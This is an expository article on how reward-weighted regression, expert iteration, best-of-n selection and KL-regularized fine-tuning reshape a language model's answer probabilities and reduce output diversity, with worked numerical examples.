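# Reward-weighted regression, control as inference and the loss of diversity in aligned language models

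## Fine-tuning as a change in the probabilities of answers

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further so that it follows instructions, answers questions well and avoids harmful output. Much of this further training relies on people's preferences between answers or on automatic grading. Fine-tuning works, but it often makes the model's answers more uniform, more confident than their accuracy warrants, and narrower in the range of opinions they express.

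Reward-weighted regression, expert iteration and control as inference are three ideas from reinforcement learning, the study of training by reward. All three describe training as reweighting the probabilities that a model already gives to its answers. If training is described this way, one can use the starting probabilities and the rewards to calculate which answers remain likely and how much variety is lost.

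### A model as a distribution over answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has probability 0.36. So for any prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible answer. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) works with these probabilities of complete sequences instead of those of single tokens. Because the probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, fine-tuning can make some answers more likely only by making others less likely.

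The policy, π, is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The reference model, π0, is the model that training starts from. The reward, r, is the number assigned to an answer during training.

### Four ways to move the probability

In supervised fine-tuning, people (or a stronger model) write good answers, and training makes those answers more probable. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues began by fine-tuning GPT-3 this way in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), using about 13,000 prompts and about 40 contractors. A model trained this way imitates the answers it was shown, so its own answers can be only about as varied as those.

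Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's comparisons of answers. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt, then trained a second network, the reward model, to score each answer. The difference between two scores represents the log-odds that a labeler prefers one answer to the other, so a gap of 1 means that a labeler prefers the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. The policy then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts probability towards high-scoring answers. A penalty keeps the policy close to the supervised model, because otherwise training drifts towards text that the reward model scores too highly.

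Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) rewrote the RLHF objective as a classification problem on pairs. For each pair, training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the reference model. The policy doesn't have to generate answers during training, which saves a lot of computing. For the family of open models in *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), a PPO run took roughly 28 hours on two machines, while a DPO run took about 4 hours on one.

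Lambert and colleagues also named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a checker replaces the reward model. The checker might compare the final number of a mathematics answer with the known solution, or test whether a reply obeys a format instruction. In their version, a correct answer earns a reward of 10 and anything else earns 0. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) describes RLVR as the dominant way to train reasoning models. Such a checker gives every correct answer the same reward, however common or unusual the method used to reach it.

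### Entropy and the two directions of KL divergence

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y)

The sum is over all answers y, and the logarithms are natural. A policy that always gives the same answer has entropy 0. With two equally likely answers the entropy is about 0.69, and with n equally likely answers it is log n. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of answers, which is easier to picture.

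Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another:

KL(P || Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]

It equals zero only when P and Q are identical. It also changes when P and Q trade places, and a good deal of the argument about lost diversity turns on that asymmetry. Take a target distribution that gives two good answers 0.5 each, and a policy that gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Then

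KL(target || policy) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) = 0.51

KL(policy || target) = 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) = 0.37

The gap widens as the policy's probability for the second answer falls. When the policy gives the two answers probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, KL(target || policy) is 1.61 and KL(policy || target) is 0.64. If the policy drops the second answer altogether, KL(target || policy) becomes infinite, while KL(policy || target) rises only to 0.69. This is because KL(target || policy) averages over the target's answers, so one that the policy never gives makes it infinite, whereas KL(policy || target) averages over the policy's own answers, so the missing answer contributes nothing.

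The policy can also make the opposite mistake, giving the second answer a probability of 0.1 when the target contains only the first. KL(target || policy) is then only 0.11, but KL(policy || target) is infinite.

From here on, forward KL means KL(target || policy) and reverse KL means KL(policy || target). The target is the distribution that would maximize the training objective if the policy could represent any distribution. For supervised fine-tuning, the target is the distribution of the demonstrations. Lambert shows in a short derivation in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that minimizing the usual supervised loss is the same as minimizing forward KL to that distribution.

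The literature is less tidy, because many authors use the same two words for the penalty that holds a policy near its reference model. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), for example, calls KL(π0 || π) forward and KL(π || π0) reverse, and reports that the reverse version worked better for mathematical reasoning. Neither of these involves the target. The usual objective in RLHF, and in RLVR where it keeps the penalty, is

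expected reward − β KL(π || π0)

where β, the regularization strength, sets how much reward must rise to justify a given departure from the reference model. The penalty alone is smallest when nothing has changed. A divergence to the target is smallest when training has finished its job. Korbak and colleagues show how the two connect: maximizing this objective is equivalent to minimizing reverse KL to a target that combines the reference model with the reward.

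In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) prove that training with the penalty reversed to KL(π0 || π) does not in general follow the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target. Reversing the penalty changes the target, and intuitions about forward KL do not carry over automatically.

The equivalence with reverse KL also requires a penalty for diverging from the reference model. Lambert states this restriction in *Lecture 10* and lists 2026 training recipes that have no such penalty, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3. So the claim in *Beyond Mode Collapse* that all current RLVR methods minimize reverse KL looks too broad.

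One more identity helps in reading claims about the penalty. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) writes it out:

−KL(π || π0) = H(π) + Σ π(y) log π0(y)

The penalty therefore contains a bonus for entropy, plus a term that favours answers that were already likely under the reference model. The paper concludes from this that a penalized policy cannot collapse, since every answer that the reference model can give keeps some probability at the optimum. This is true but rather weak, because that probability may be so small that nobody will ever see the answer.

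### What "diversity" can mean

Researchers who report that fine-tuning reduces diversity have measured several different things, and some of their apparent disagreements probably come down to that.

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) distinguish per-input variety, among answers to the same prompt, from cross-input variety, among answers to different prompts. They sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts, then measured per-input variety by comparing the 16 answers to each prompt and cross-input variety by pooling one answer from each prompt. A model that always gave the same answer to a given question would score zero on per-input variety but could still score well on cross-input variety. A model that opens every reply with the same pleasantry loses some cross-input variety, even if the rest of the content varies.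 In their experiments, RLHF substantially reduced per-input variety and reduced cross-input variety less.

Diversity of wording and diversity of meaning can also change in opposite directions. Some measures count distinct runs of words. Semantic diversity is instead the average distance between vectors that represent the meaning of each answer. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports both kinds of measure for a reasoning version of the open model Olmo 3 on story-writing prompts. The score for varied wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 after fine-tuning, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

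Measures of diversity also differ in whether they count bad answers. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, observe that random tokens are maximally diverse but useless, so they count only the distinct meanings among valid answers and divide by the number of samples. A program is valid if it runs and returns something on every test input, and two programs have the same meaning if their outputs agree on all the tests. By this measure, preference-tuned models scored higher than base models. Their valid programs were more alike, but there were so many more of them that the number of distinct valid programs was higher. The measure suits a user who wants many working programs. It is less suited to testing whether some good answers have crowded out others, because a higher yield of valid programs can hide the crowding. Testing for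 that requires measuring the variety among correct answers alone.

*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes how evenly a model divides probability among next tokens, or its spread of confidence, from how varied its finished texts are. It finds that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect the two differently. Confidence matters mostly for calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A model that gives a probability of 0.99 to answers that are right 70% of the time is overconfident, however varied its texts are.

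Spread of opinion is the hardest kind of diversity to infer from these numbers, because a hundred essays can argue differently and still all take the same side. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that a model could keep a high statistical spread on their metrics while losing viewpoints, or look collapsed while keeping the viewpoints that matter.

### Wanted and unwanted losses

Fine-tuning is meant to remove some diversity. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model that faithfully imitates human text might repeat it in half of its answers on the topic. Removing this error is desirable, even though it lowers the entropy of the answers.

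How much of the lost diversity is wanted seems to vary a lot by task. Karouzos and colleagues compared the fall in semantic diversity among all answers with the fall among correct answers only. On IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, 83% of the fall remained when they counted only correct answers. On HumanEval, a programming test, less than 10% remained, although a separate measure showed that the fine-tuned model's correct programs were rather similar in structure.

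A small example makes it possible to follow both kinds of loss exactly. Suppose that a prompt has only four possible answers.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Answers A and B are equally good, but the reference model gives A a higher probability. C is the best answer but rare, and D is poor. The reference model's average reward is 0.70, and its entropy is 1.22, or about 3.4 effective answers out of a possible 4.

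We can compare it with three policies that training might produce. The first drops D and divides its probability among the other answers in proportion to their original probabilities. The second moves all of B's probability to A. The third always answers C.

| Policy | A | B | C | D | Average reward | Entropy | Effective answers among A, B, C | KL(π \|\| π0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
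| Reference | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 1.22 | 2.46 | 0 |
| D dropped | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.825 | 0.90 | 2.46 | 0.22 |
| B moved to A | 0.7 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.46 | 0.24 |
| C only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 | 2.30 |

Entropy alone does not distinguish dropping D from moving B to A. Both changes produce models with similar entropy, about equally far from the reference model. But dropping D raises the reward and preserves the variety among good answers, while moving B to A removes a good answer for no benefit.

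Training on reward alone would aim for the C-only policy. Korbak and colleagues stress that this kind of collapse does not depend on a faulty reward or poor exploration, because if C really is the best answer, the optimum is to say C every time. With the penalty at β = 0.1, the C-only policy scores 1.00 − 0.23 = 0.77, the policy that merely drops D scores 0.80, and a mixture weighted towards C scores 0.84. At β = 0.01, the C-only policy scores far higher than the policy that drops D, 0.98 against 0.82. In control as inference, the best mixture at any β is found by multiplying each reference probability by an exponential of the reward.

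## Reward-weighted regression: imitating answers in proportion to reward

Reward-weighted regression (RWR) multiplies each answer's probability by its reward, rather than by an exponential of the reward, and repeats this in every round of training. This makes it the simplest of the three ideas to calculate with. In theory, exact RWR eventually gives up all but the highest-reward answers, but it doesn't change the relative probabilities of equally good answers.

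### From a payoff rule to robot arms

RWR grew out of the relative payoff procedure, a learning rule that Hinton published in 1989. Many reinforcement learning methods make small changes to a policy, each in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. Hinton's rule can change a policy a great deal in one step, which might lower the expected reward. In *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1997) gave conditions under which every step raises it. Their proof treats the rule as a form of expectation–maximization, a statistical method for fitting a model to incomplete data. The method alternates between weighting the possible values of the missing data and refitting the model to the weighted data, and in RWR the weights come from the rewards.

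The name comes from Peters and Schaal's (2007) *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*. They wanted a robot arm to learn which motor commands produce a desired hand movement, without a hand-built model of the arm's physics. Their policy was a normal distribution centred on a linear function of the arm's state, so refitting it is a linear regression that weights each sampled command by its transformed reward. A simulated arm with three joints learned to trace a figure eight after about two hours of training.

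In that task, each command earned its reward immediately. *Policy search for motor primitives in robotics* (Kober and Peters, 2010) extended the method to whole episodes, where many actions lead to one total reward. This is closer to the setting of a language model that writes an answer token by token and gets a single reward at the end.

### One round and its exact result

For a language model, a round of RWR starts with the current policy, πₙ, generating answers to a prompt. A reward model or checker then grades them. Finally, supervised training fits a new policy to the same answers, counting each in proportion to its reward, so an answer with a reward of 0.8 counts four times as much as one with 0.2. The new policy is the one that maximizes

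Σ rᵢ log π(yᵢ)

where the sum is over the sampled answers. This is a weighted version of maximum likelihood, the usual criterion in supervised training. If every reward is 0 or 1, it amounts to discarding the failures and imitating the rest.

Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, worked out what the refit produces when nothing is approximate. With unlimited samples, the sum becomes an average over the policy's answers:

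Σ πₙ(y) r(y) log π(y)

Let Vₙ be the policy's mean reward, Σ πₙ(y) r(y). Dividing the expression by Vₙ doesn't change which policy maximizes it, but it turns the weights into a probability distribution, f(y) = πₙ(y) r(y) / Vₙ. For any policy π,

Σ f(y) log f(y) − Σ f(y) log π(y) = KL(f || π)

The refit minimizes a forward KL divergence with f as its target, so the best fit is π = f.

The general version covers tasks with many steps:

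πₙ₊₁(a | s) = πₙ(a | s) × Qₙ(s, a) / Vₙ(s)

Here s is the current state and a is an action. Qₙ(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy πₙ afterwards. Vₙ(s) is the average of Qₙ(s, a) over the actions the policy might take in that state. An action gains probability if Qₙ(s, a) is above Vₙ(s) and loses probability if it is below.

There are two ways to fit a language model into this scheme. The state can be the prompt plus the text so far, with the next token as the action, or it can be the prompt alone, with the whole answer as the action. If the only reward is a grade for the finished answer, both give the same result. Q for a token is then simply V for the text that includes that token. When we multiply the factors Q/V along an answer, each Q cancels the next V, leaving only the final reward divided by the mean reward for the prompt:

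πₙ₊₁(y) = πₙ(y) r(y) / Vₙ

Each round multiplies by r(y) again, so after n rounds

πₙ(y) ∝ π0(y) r(y)ⁿ

where ∝ means "proportional to", because the probabilities still have to sum to one. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, derive this closed form for the same update, which they study under the name success conditioning.

### Why the mean reward cannot fall

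The proof of improvement takes only two lines:

Vₙ₊₁ = Σ πₙ₊₁(y) r(y) = Σ πₙ(y) r(y)² / Vₙ

Vₙ₊₁ − Vₙ = [Σ πₙ(y) r(y)² − Vₙ²] / Vₙ = Varₙ(r) / Vₙ

The variance of the rewards is never negative, so the mean reward never falls, and it rises whenever the policy gives answers with different rewards. Štrupl and colleagues prove the same for tasks with many steps, where an improvement in later states also raises the value of the actions that lead to them.

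Dividing by Vₙ again gives the relative gain, Varₙ(r) / Vₙ². This equals the χ² divergence between the new policy and the old one, which is the average squared proportional change in an answer's probability. Russo (2026) proves a general form of this identity in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*. If an exact update barely improves the average reward, it also barely changes the policy, so a failure is easy to notice and does no damage.

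### Convergence and its assumptions

Štrupl and colleagues proved that the mean reward not only improves steadily but converges to the highest achievable value, and that the policy concentrates on the best actions. The proof assumes that every reward is positive, that the initial policy gives every action some probability, and that there is no function approximation, meaning that the policy can set the probability of every action in every state independently, using exact values of Q and V. It also assumes continuity conditions, which matter only when states or actions form a continuum.

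Language models don't meet the last condition. One network handles all prompts, so making an answer to one prompt more probable can change the answers to another. Štrupl and colleagues observe that when the fit is imperfect, errors count for more in states the policy visits often and that already have a high value. For a language model, this would favour the prompts it already answers well.

Brun and Sun also allow rewards of zero. In their version, the policy converges to the best result available from actions that the initial policy could already take. RWR only multiplies existing probabilities, so it can't produce an answer whose probability was zero. It also can't recover an answer that has received a reward of zero, even if the checker made a mistake.

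In the example of four answers from the previous section, A and B have rewards of 0.8, C has 1.0 and D has 0.2. The formula gives these results:

| Rounds | A | B | C | D | Mean reward | Effective answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.700 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 0.571 | 0.229 | 0.143 | 0.057 | 0.794 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.576 | 0.230 | 0.180 | 0.014 | 0.827 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 0.497 | 0.199 | 0.304 | 0.000 | 0.861 | 2.8 |
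| 10 | 0.306 | 0.123 | 0.571 | 0.000 | 0.914 | 2.6 |
| 30 | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.991 | 0.000 | 0.998 | 1.1 |

The poor answer, D, disappears almost at once. A and B gain probability at first because their reward of 0.8 is above the mean. After two rounds the mean has passed 0.8, and they then lose probability, although their rewards haven't changed. C overtakes A in round 8. A is 2.5 times as likely as B in every row.

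The number of training rounds therefore matters a lot. The first five produce more than half of the possible gain in reward and mostly remove D. The next 25 produce the rest by removing A and B.

### Unequal rewards: collapse onto the best answer

Every round multiplies the ratio of C to A by 1.0/0.8, or 1.25. Any factor above 1 eventually produces the same collapse, but smaller factors take more rounds. If C's reward were 0.801, C would need more than 5,200 rounds to reach a probability of 0.99, compared with 30 in the table.

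Brun and Sun give an upper limit on the number of rounds needed to bring the mean reward within ε of the best available. Let p be the initial probability of the best answers and ρ the ratio of the best reward to the second best. Then it is enough to run

log[(1 − p) / (pε)] / log ρ

rounds. With p = 0.1, ρ = 1.25 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 31 rounds, while the exact calculation needs 22. They also prove a limit that doesn't depend on ρ at all, log(1/p) / ε, which here is 231 rounds. So when two answers are nearly tied, the policy can collect almost all of the available reward long before it collapses. Continuing to train would then cost a lot of variety for a negligible gain.

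There is some evidence of this collapse outside language models. *SIFR* (2026) studies flow models, which generate data by gradually transforming random noise. It reports that repeatedly sampling from such a model and fine-tuning it on reward-weighted samples fails in practice, partly because probability piles up near the samples with the highest reward. Another reason it gives is that the weights are all positive, so nothing pushes the model directly away from poor samples.

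### Equal rewards: unchanged proportions

The ratio of A to B stays at 2.5 because each round multiplies both by the same number. If C's reward were also 0.8, exact RWR would converge to the earlier policy that only drops D, which keeps all of the original variety among good answers. Because the grader gives C a reward of 1.0 instead, RWR converges to the policy that always answers C.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives every correct answer the same reward, so an exact reward-weighted regression (RWR) update would leave their relative probabilities unchanged. If those probabilities change in practice, the cause is something other than the exact update.

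The formula π0 rⁿ guarantees that tied best answers keep their original proportions, but the convergence theorem doesn't. Štrupl and colleagues define convergence so that only the total probability of the tied best actions matters, and the split among them can differ or even keep oscillating. A policy that always answered A would satisfy the theorem as well as one that kept the original proportions. The formula applies to whole answers with fixed grades, and individual tokens can behave differently. Two opening words might both allow a perfect answer, but if the policy currently makes more mistakes after one of them, that word has a lower Q and becomes less likely relative to the other.

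Preserving the proportions also requires a complete refit in each round. (It requires unlimited samples too, since with finite ones the ratio drifts at random.) Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, studied what happens when training takes a fixed number of gradient steps before sampling again. With one step per round, the method becomes REINFORCE, a classic algorithm that follows the gradient of expected reward. For a policy with a separate adjustable score for each answer, one such step changes the score by

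learning rate × π(y) × [r(y) − V]

In the example, with a learning rate of 1, A's score rises by 0.05 and B's by 0.02, so the ratio of A to B grows from 2.50 to 2.58. Once the mean reward is above 0.8, A's score falls faster than B's, and the ratio shrinks again. An incomplete fit can therefore disturb the balance between equally good answers even without sampling noise.

Wang and colleagues prove that training still converges to the best answer for any fixed number of steps per round. They assume a single best answer, positive rewards, unlimited samples and a sufficiently small learning rate, and they leave open how much of this carries over to realistic training. Under exact RWR the best answer never loses probability along the way, because its reward is never below the mean, but REINFORCE can lower its probability at first if it starts out rare. In simulations with 10 and 100 possible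 answers, REINFORCE stayed near the second-best answer for a long time, whereas training with 512 steps per round moved steadily towards the best one.

### Changing the reward scale

RWR can't use negative rewards, because they would produce negative probabilities. Adding a constant to every reward can fix this, but it slows training because the update depends on the ratios between rewards. In the example, adding 1 to each reward reduces the ratio between the best and second-best answers from 1.25 to 1.11. The probability of C then takes 63 rounds to pass 0.99, instead of 30.

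Adding a constant can't make every reward positive when rewards have no lower bound, as in Peters and Schaal's robot task. They used an exponential transformation and let the algorithm adjust its steepness during training, which made convergence four times as fast in a simple example. They also set out conditions that were supposed to leave the best policy unchanged, including that a higher reward must always get a higher transformed value.

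Štrupl and colleagues show with a small counterexample that these conditions aren't enough. One action always gives a reward of 1. Another gives 2 a third of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2/3, so the first action is better. If each reward r is replaced with 3ʳ, the first action gives 3, but the second gives 9 a third of the time and 1 otherwise, for an average of about 3.67. RWR would then converge to the second action. For this reason, their proof allows only linear transformations, which preserve the order of averages.

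This objection seems decisive against the general theorem but less serious for answers with fixed grades. If the same answer always gets the same reward, an exponential preserves the ranking of answers. But when grades vary, for example because raters disagree, an exponential favours an answer that a few raters love over one that everybody likes. Russo finds a related trade-off for thresholding, where only returns above a cutoff count as successes. Thresholding can speed up improvement, but it may move the policy away from the true objective.

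### Limiting the size of each step

Large updates can also discard useful alternatives before training has explored them. In *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, Peters, Mülling and Altun (2010) were concerned that a policy that takes the best action seen so far improves quickly and then gets stuck. Their method maximizes expected reward while keeping the KL divergence from the sampled data below a chosen limit, ε. It multiplies each action's old probability by an exponential of how much better the action is than expected, and calculates the steepness of the exponential from ε.

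The limit didn't fully solve the problem. In a simulated table-tennis task, the method chose among prepared strokes. It started with a success rate of about 24% and could converge prematurely at about 39%. With a better starting policy, it reached up to 59%.

Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, simplified the approach. They weight each sampled action by

exp[(R − V) / β]

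where R is the total reward that followed the action, V is the average for that state, and the difference is called the advantage. The derivation again starts from a limit on KL divergence, but in practice they fix β in advance. For a single prompt, subtracting V changes nothing, because it scales every answer's weight by the same factor. It matters when one network has to fit many states, since otherwise states where everything scores well would dominate, and Peng and colleagues found it crucial to performance. They also cap very large weights to keep training stable, which means that all actions above the cap count equally.

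Neither method limits the total distance that a policy travels over many rounds. If each round samples from the latest policy, n rounds of exact advantage weighting on whole answers give

πₙ(y) ∝ π0(y) exp[n r(y) / β]

Ten rounds at β = 1 therefore have the same effect as one round at β = 0.1. In the four-answer example with β = 1, the probability of C passes 0.99 after 33 rounds, only slightly later than under plain RWR. The penalty in RLHF, by contrast, measures distance from the original reference model throughout training, so further rounds don't weaken it.

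## Expert iteration and best-of-n selection

RWR trains a policy on its own answers, good and bad, and gives the good ones more weight. In expert iteration, a slower procedure called the expert first finds better answers than the policy usually gives, and the policy then learns to imitate them. How much variety survives depends mostly on how the expert selects answers. Selecting every answer that meets a fixed pass mark removes the bad ones in the first round and changes nothing after that. Picking the best of several samples narrows the policy further in every round, and much faster than RWR does.

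### Search and imitation in Hex

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, introduced expert iteration for Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges. The expert is Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many games from a position and spends more simulations on the moves that are doing well. The policy is a neural network called the apprentice. In each round, the apprentice plays against itself to produce positions, the search finds good moves for them, and a network is trained to predict the results of the search. The new network then guides the next search towards promising moves, so the expert improves too.

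A search steered by a trained network won 97% of its games against the same search without one, whereas doubling the number of simulations gave a win rate of only 56%. The final program beat MoHex 1.0, a former champion.

Anthony and colleagues also compared training the network to imitate the single move that the search chose with training it to imitate the share of simulations that the search spent on each move. Both networks predicted the chosen move about equally well, but the one trained on shares was about 50 Elo points stronger, enough to win roughly 57% of games between the two. When two moves are almost equally good, training on shares keeps both in the policy instead of treating the chosen move as clearly better.

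### Sampling in place of search

Instead of using tree search, most language-model versions of expert iteration simply sample answers and keep the good ones. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) prompted GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to write out its reasoning before answering. They kept the reasoning that led to a correct answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, and used the new model to generate the next round's data. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the resulting model scored 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model 30 times larger.

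A problem that the model never solves adds nothing to the training data, so this loop eventually stalls. Zelikman and colleagues therefore gave the model the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and trained on that reasoning with the hint removed. This adds answers to the training data that the model would rarely have found alone. But in preliminary tests for *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) found that this method produced many more solutions with a correct answer but faulty reasoning.

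Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) scores answers with a learned reward model and keeps those above a threshold, which it raises in successive training steps. Singh and colleagues simplified ReST for tasks where a checker marks answers right or wrong. *RAFT* (2023) repeatedly samples answers, ranks them by reward and trains on the best.

### Filtering as conditioning

Filtering is RWR with rewards of 0 and 1. Singh and colleagues derive it from the same expectation–maximization argument that Dayan and Hinton used. Suppose that a share p of the reference model's answers pass. The mean reward is then p, and the RWR update becomes

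π₁(y) = π0(y) / p if y passes, and 0 otherwise

With a pass/fail reward, exact reward weighting produces the reference model conditioned on passing. Every answer from this new policy passes, so the next round multiplies each answer's probability by a reward of 1 and divides by a mean reward of 1. Further rounds therefore leave the policy unchanged.

In the four-answer example, A, B and C pass a threshold of 0.8, so filtering produces the earlier policy that only dropped D. The KL divergence from the reference model is log(1/p), where p is the probability that an answer sampled from the reference model passes. Here p is also 0.8, which gives a divergence of 0.22. On a hard problem where only 1% of answers pass, the divergence would be 4.6, but the correct answers would keep their relative probabilities. A large KL divergence therefore doesn't prove that training has narrowed the range of good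 answers.

The threshold matters more than the number of rounds. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.9, as a schedule like ReST's might, leaves only C. This can't happen with a checker that scores every answer 0 for wrong or 1 for right, because every threshold between 0 and 1 passes the same answers.

Practical versions often depart from exact conditioning, in ways that can reduce or increase diversity. STaR generates one answer per problem by greedy decoding, choosing the most likely token at each step. In the example (treating each answer as one token), it would generate only A, and exact training on that would produce a policy that always answers A. Other implementations take many samples and delete duplicates. With 96 samples, A, B and C would almost certainly all appear, and each would count once. The policy would then give each a probability of one third, which is more varied than the reference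 model's correct answers.

### The best-of-n distribution

Best-of-n selection draws n answers from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Let F(y) be the probability that a single sample scores no higher than y, and F₋(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The winner scores no higher than y only if all n samples do, so

π⁽ⁿ⁾(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F₋(y)ⁿ

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves this for answers with distinct rewards. If several answers have the same reward, the formula gives their total probability, and choosing at random among the tied samples divides that total in proportion to the answers' probabilities under the reference model.

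With n = 4, D wins only if all four samples are D, which has probability 0.2⁴, or 0.002. The probability that no sample is C is 0.9⁴, or 0.656, so C wins with probability 0.344. A and B share the remaining 0.654 in the ratio 2.5 to 1, so A wins with probability 0.468 and B with probability 0.187.

There is also a limit on how far best-of-n can move from the reference model:

KL(π⁽ⁿ⁾ || π0) ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

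To see why, line up the answers from worst to best along the interval from 0 to 1, giving each a length equal to its probability. Sampling an answer is then the same as drawing a uniform random number u, and best-of-n takes the largest of n such numbers. The largest has density n uⁿ⁻¹, and the average of log u under that density is −1/n. Its KL divergence from the uniform distribution is therefore

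log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

Mapping the number back to the answer merges all the points in a segment. Merging can't increase a KL divergence, so the formula gives an upper bound on the divergence between the answer distributions.

Many earlier papers treated the formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues show that it can be far too high, using an example with two equally likely answers, one right and one wrong. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit and gives 3.6 at n = 100. In the four-answer example with n = 4, the true value is 0.37 and the formula gives 0.64. The formula is fairly accurate when every answer is so improbable that n samples rarely contain a repeat, which is often true of long texts with distinct scores.

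### Repeated selection

A second round of best-of-n draws its samples from the first round's policy. The first round replaced F with Fⁿ, so the second replaces Fⁿ with (Fⁿ)ⁿ, which is F^(n²). Two rounds of best-of-4 are therefore equivalent to a single best-of-16, and three rounds to a best-of-64.

| Selection | A | B | C | D | Mean reward | KL(π \|\| π0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.700 | 0 |
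| Filter at 0.8, any number of rounds | 0.625 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.825 | 0.22 |
| Best-of-4, one round | 0.468 | 0.187 | 0.344 | 0.002 | 0.868 | 0.37 |
| Best-of-4, two rounds | 0.132 | 0.053 | 0.815 | 0.000 | 0.963 | 1.46 |
| Best-of-4, three rounds | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.999 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 2.29 |

RWR took 30 rounds to raise the probability of C to 0.99. Best-of-4 takes three, and it would still take three if C's reward were barely above 0.8, because the selection depends only on how the rewards rank.

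Because best-of-n ignores the size of a gap, it can also eliminate answers that are practically as good as the winner. If A scored 0.801 and B 0.800, one round of best-of-4 would raise the ratio of A to B from 2.5 to about 26. Learned reward models give scores on a continuous scale, so exact ties must be rare, and noise alone can determine which of two good answers remains. With a right-or-wrong checker, all correct answers tie, so repeated best-of-n does no more than approach the filtered distribution.

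### Retraining on what people choose

People also do this kind of selection without meaning to train anything. Image generators often show several pictures for one prompt, users pick their favourite, and the chosen pictures end up in datasets for later models. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) models this as a noisy best-of-K, in which a user sees K samples and picks one with probability proportional to e^r. No answer's probability can grow more than K-fold in a round, so a small K slows the change.

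They prove that the average of e^r rises in every round by at least

[(K − 1)/K] × Var(e^r) / e^(r*)

where r* is the highest reward. The average converges to its maximum, and the variance of the reward vanishes. If the initial model gives the top-scoring answers some probability, the policy converges to those answers in their original proportions. This is stronger than the convergence theorem for RWR, which left the split between tied answers open. It assumes that the model can represent any distribution and that samples are unlimited.

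Ferbach and colleagues tested the idea on a generator of small images in ten classes. In each round they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that an image showed an aeroplane, the model collapsed to aeroplanes within ten rounds. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it predicted, the class proportions still became more and more unequal. This reward wasn't designed to favour any class, but some classes are easier to recognize.

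Adding real data in every round kept the classes roughly equal when one third of the data was curated and two thirds was real. The reward rose and then levelled off. The theory also limits the KL divergence from the real data, provided that the curated share is below 1/K, where K is the number of candidates per choice. With four candidates and one fifth of the data curated, the limit is 1.39.

In the four-answer example, if half of each round's data comes from the original reference model and half from best-of-4 on the current policy, C settles at a probability of 0.52 instead of approaching 1, and A and B keep 0.27 and 0.11. But the bad answer D also stays, at 0.10, because fresh reference data preserves bad answers along with good ones.

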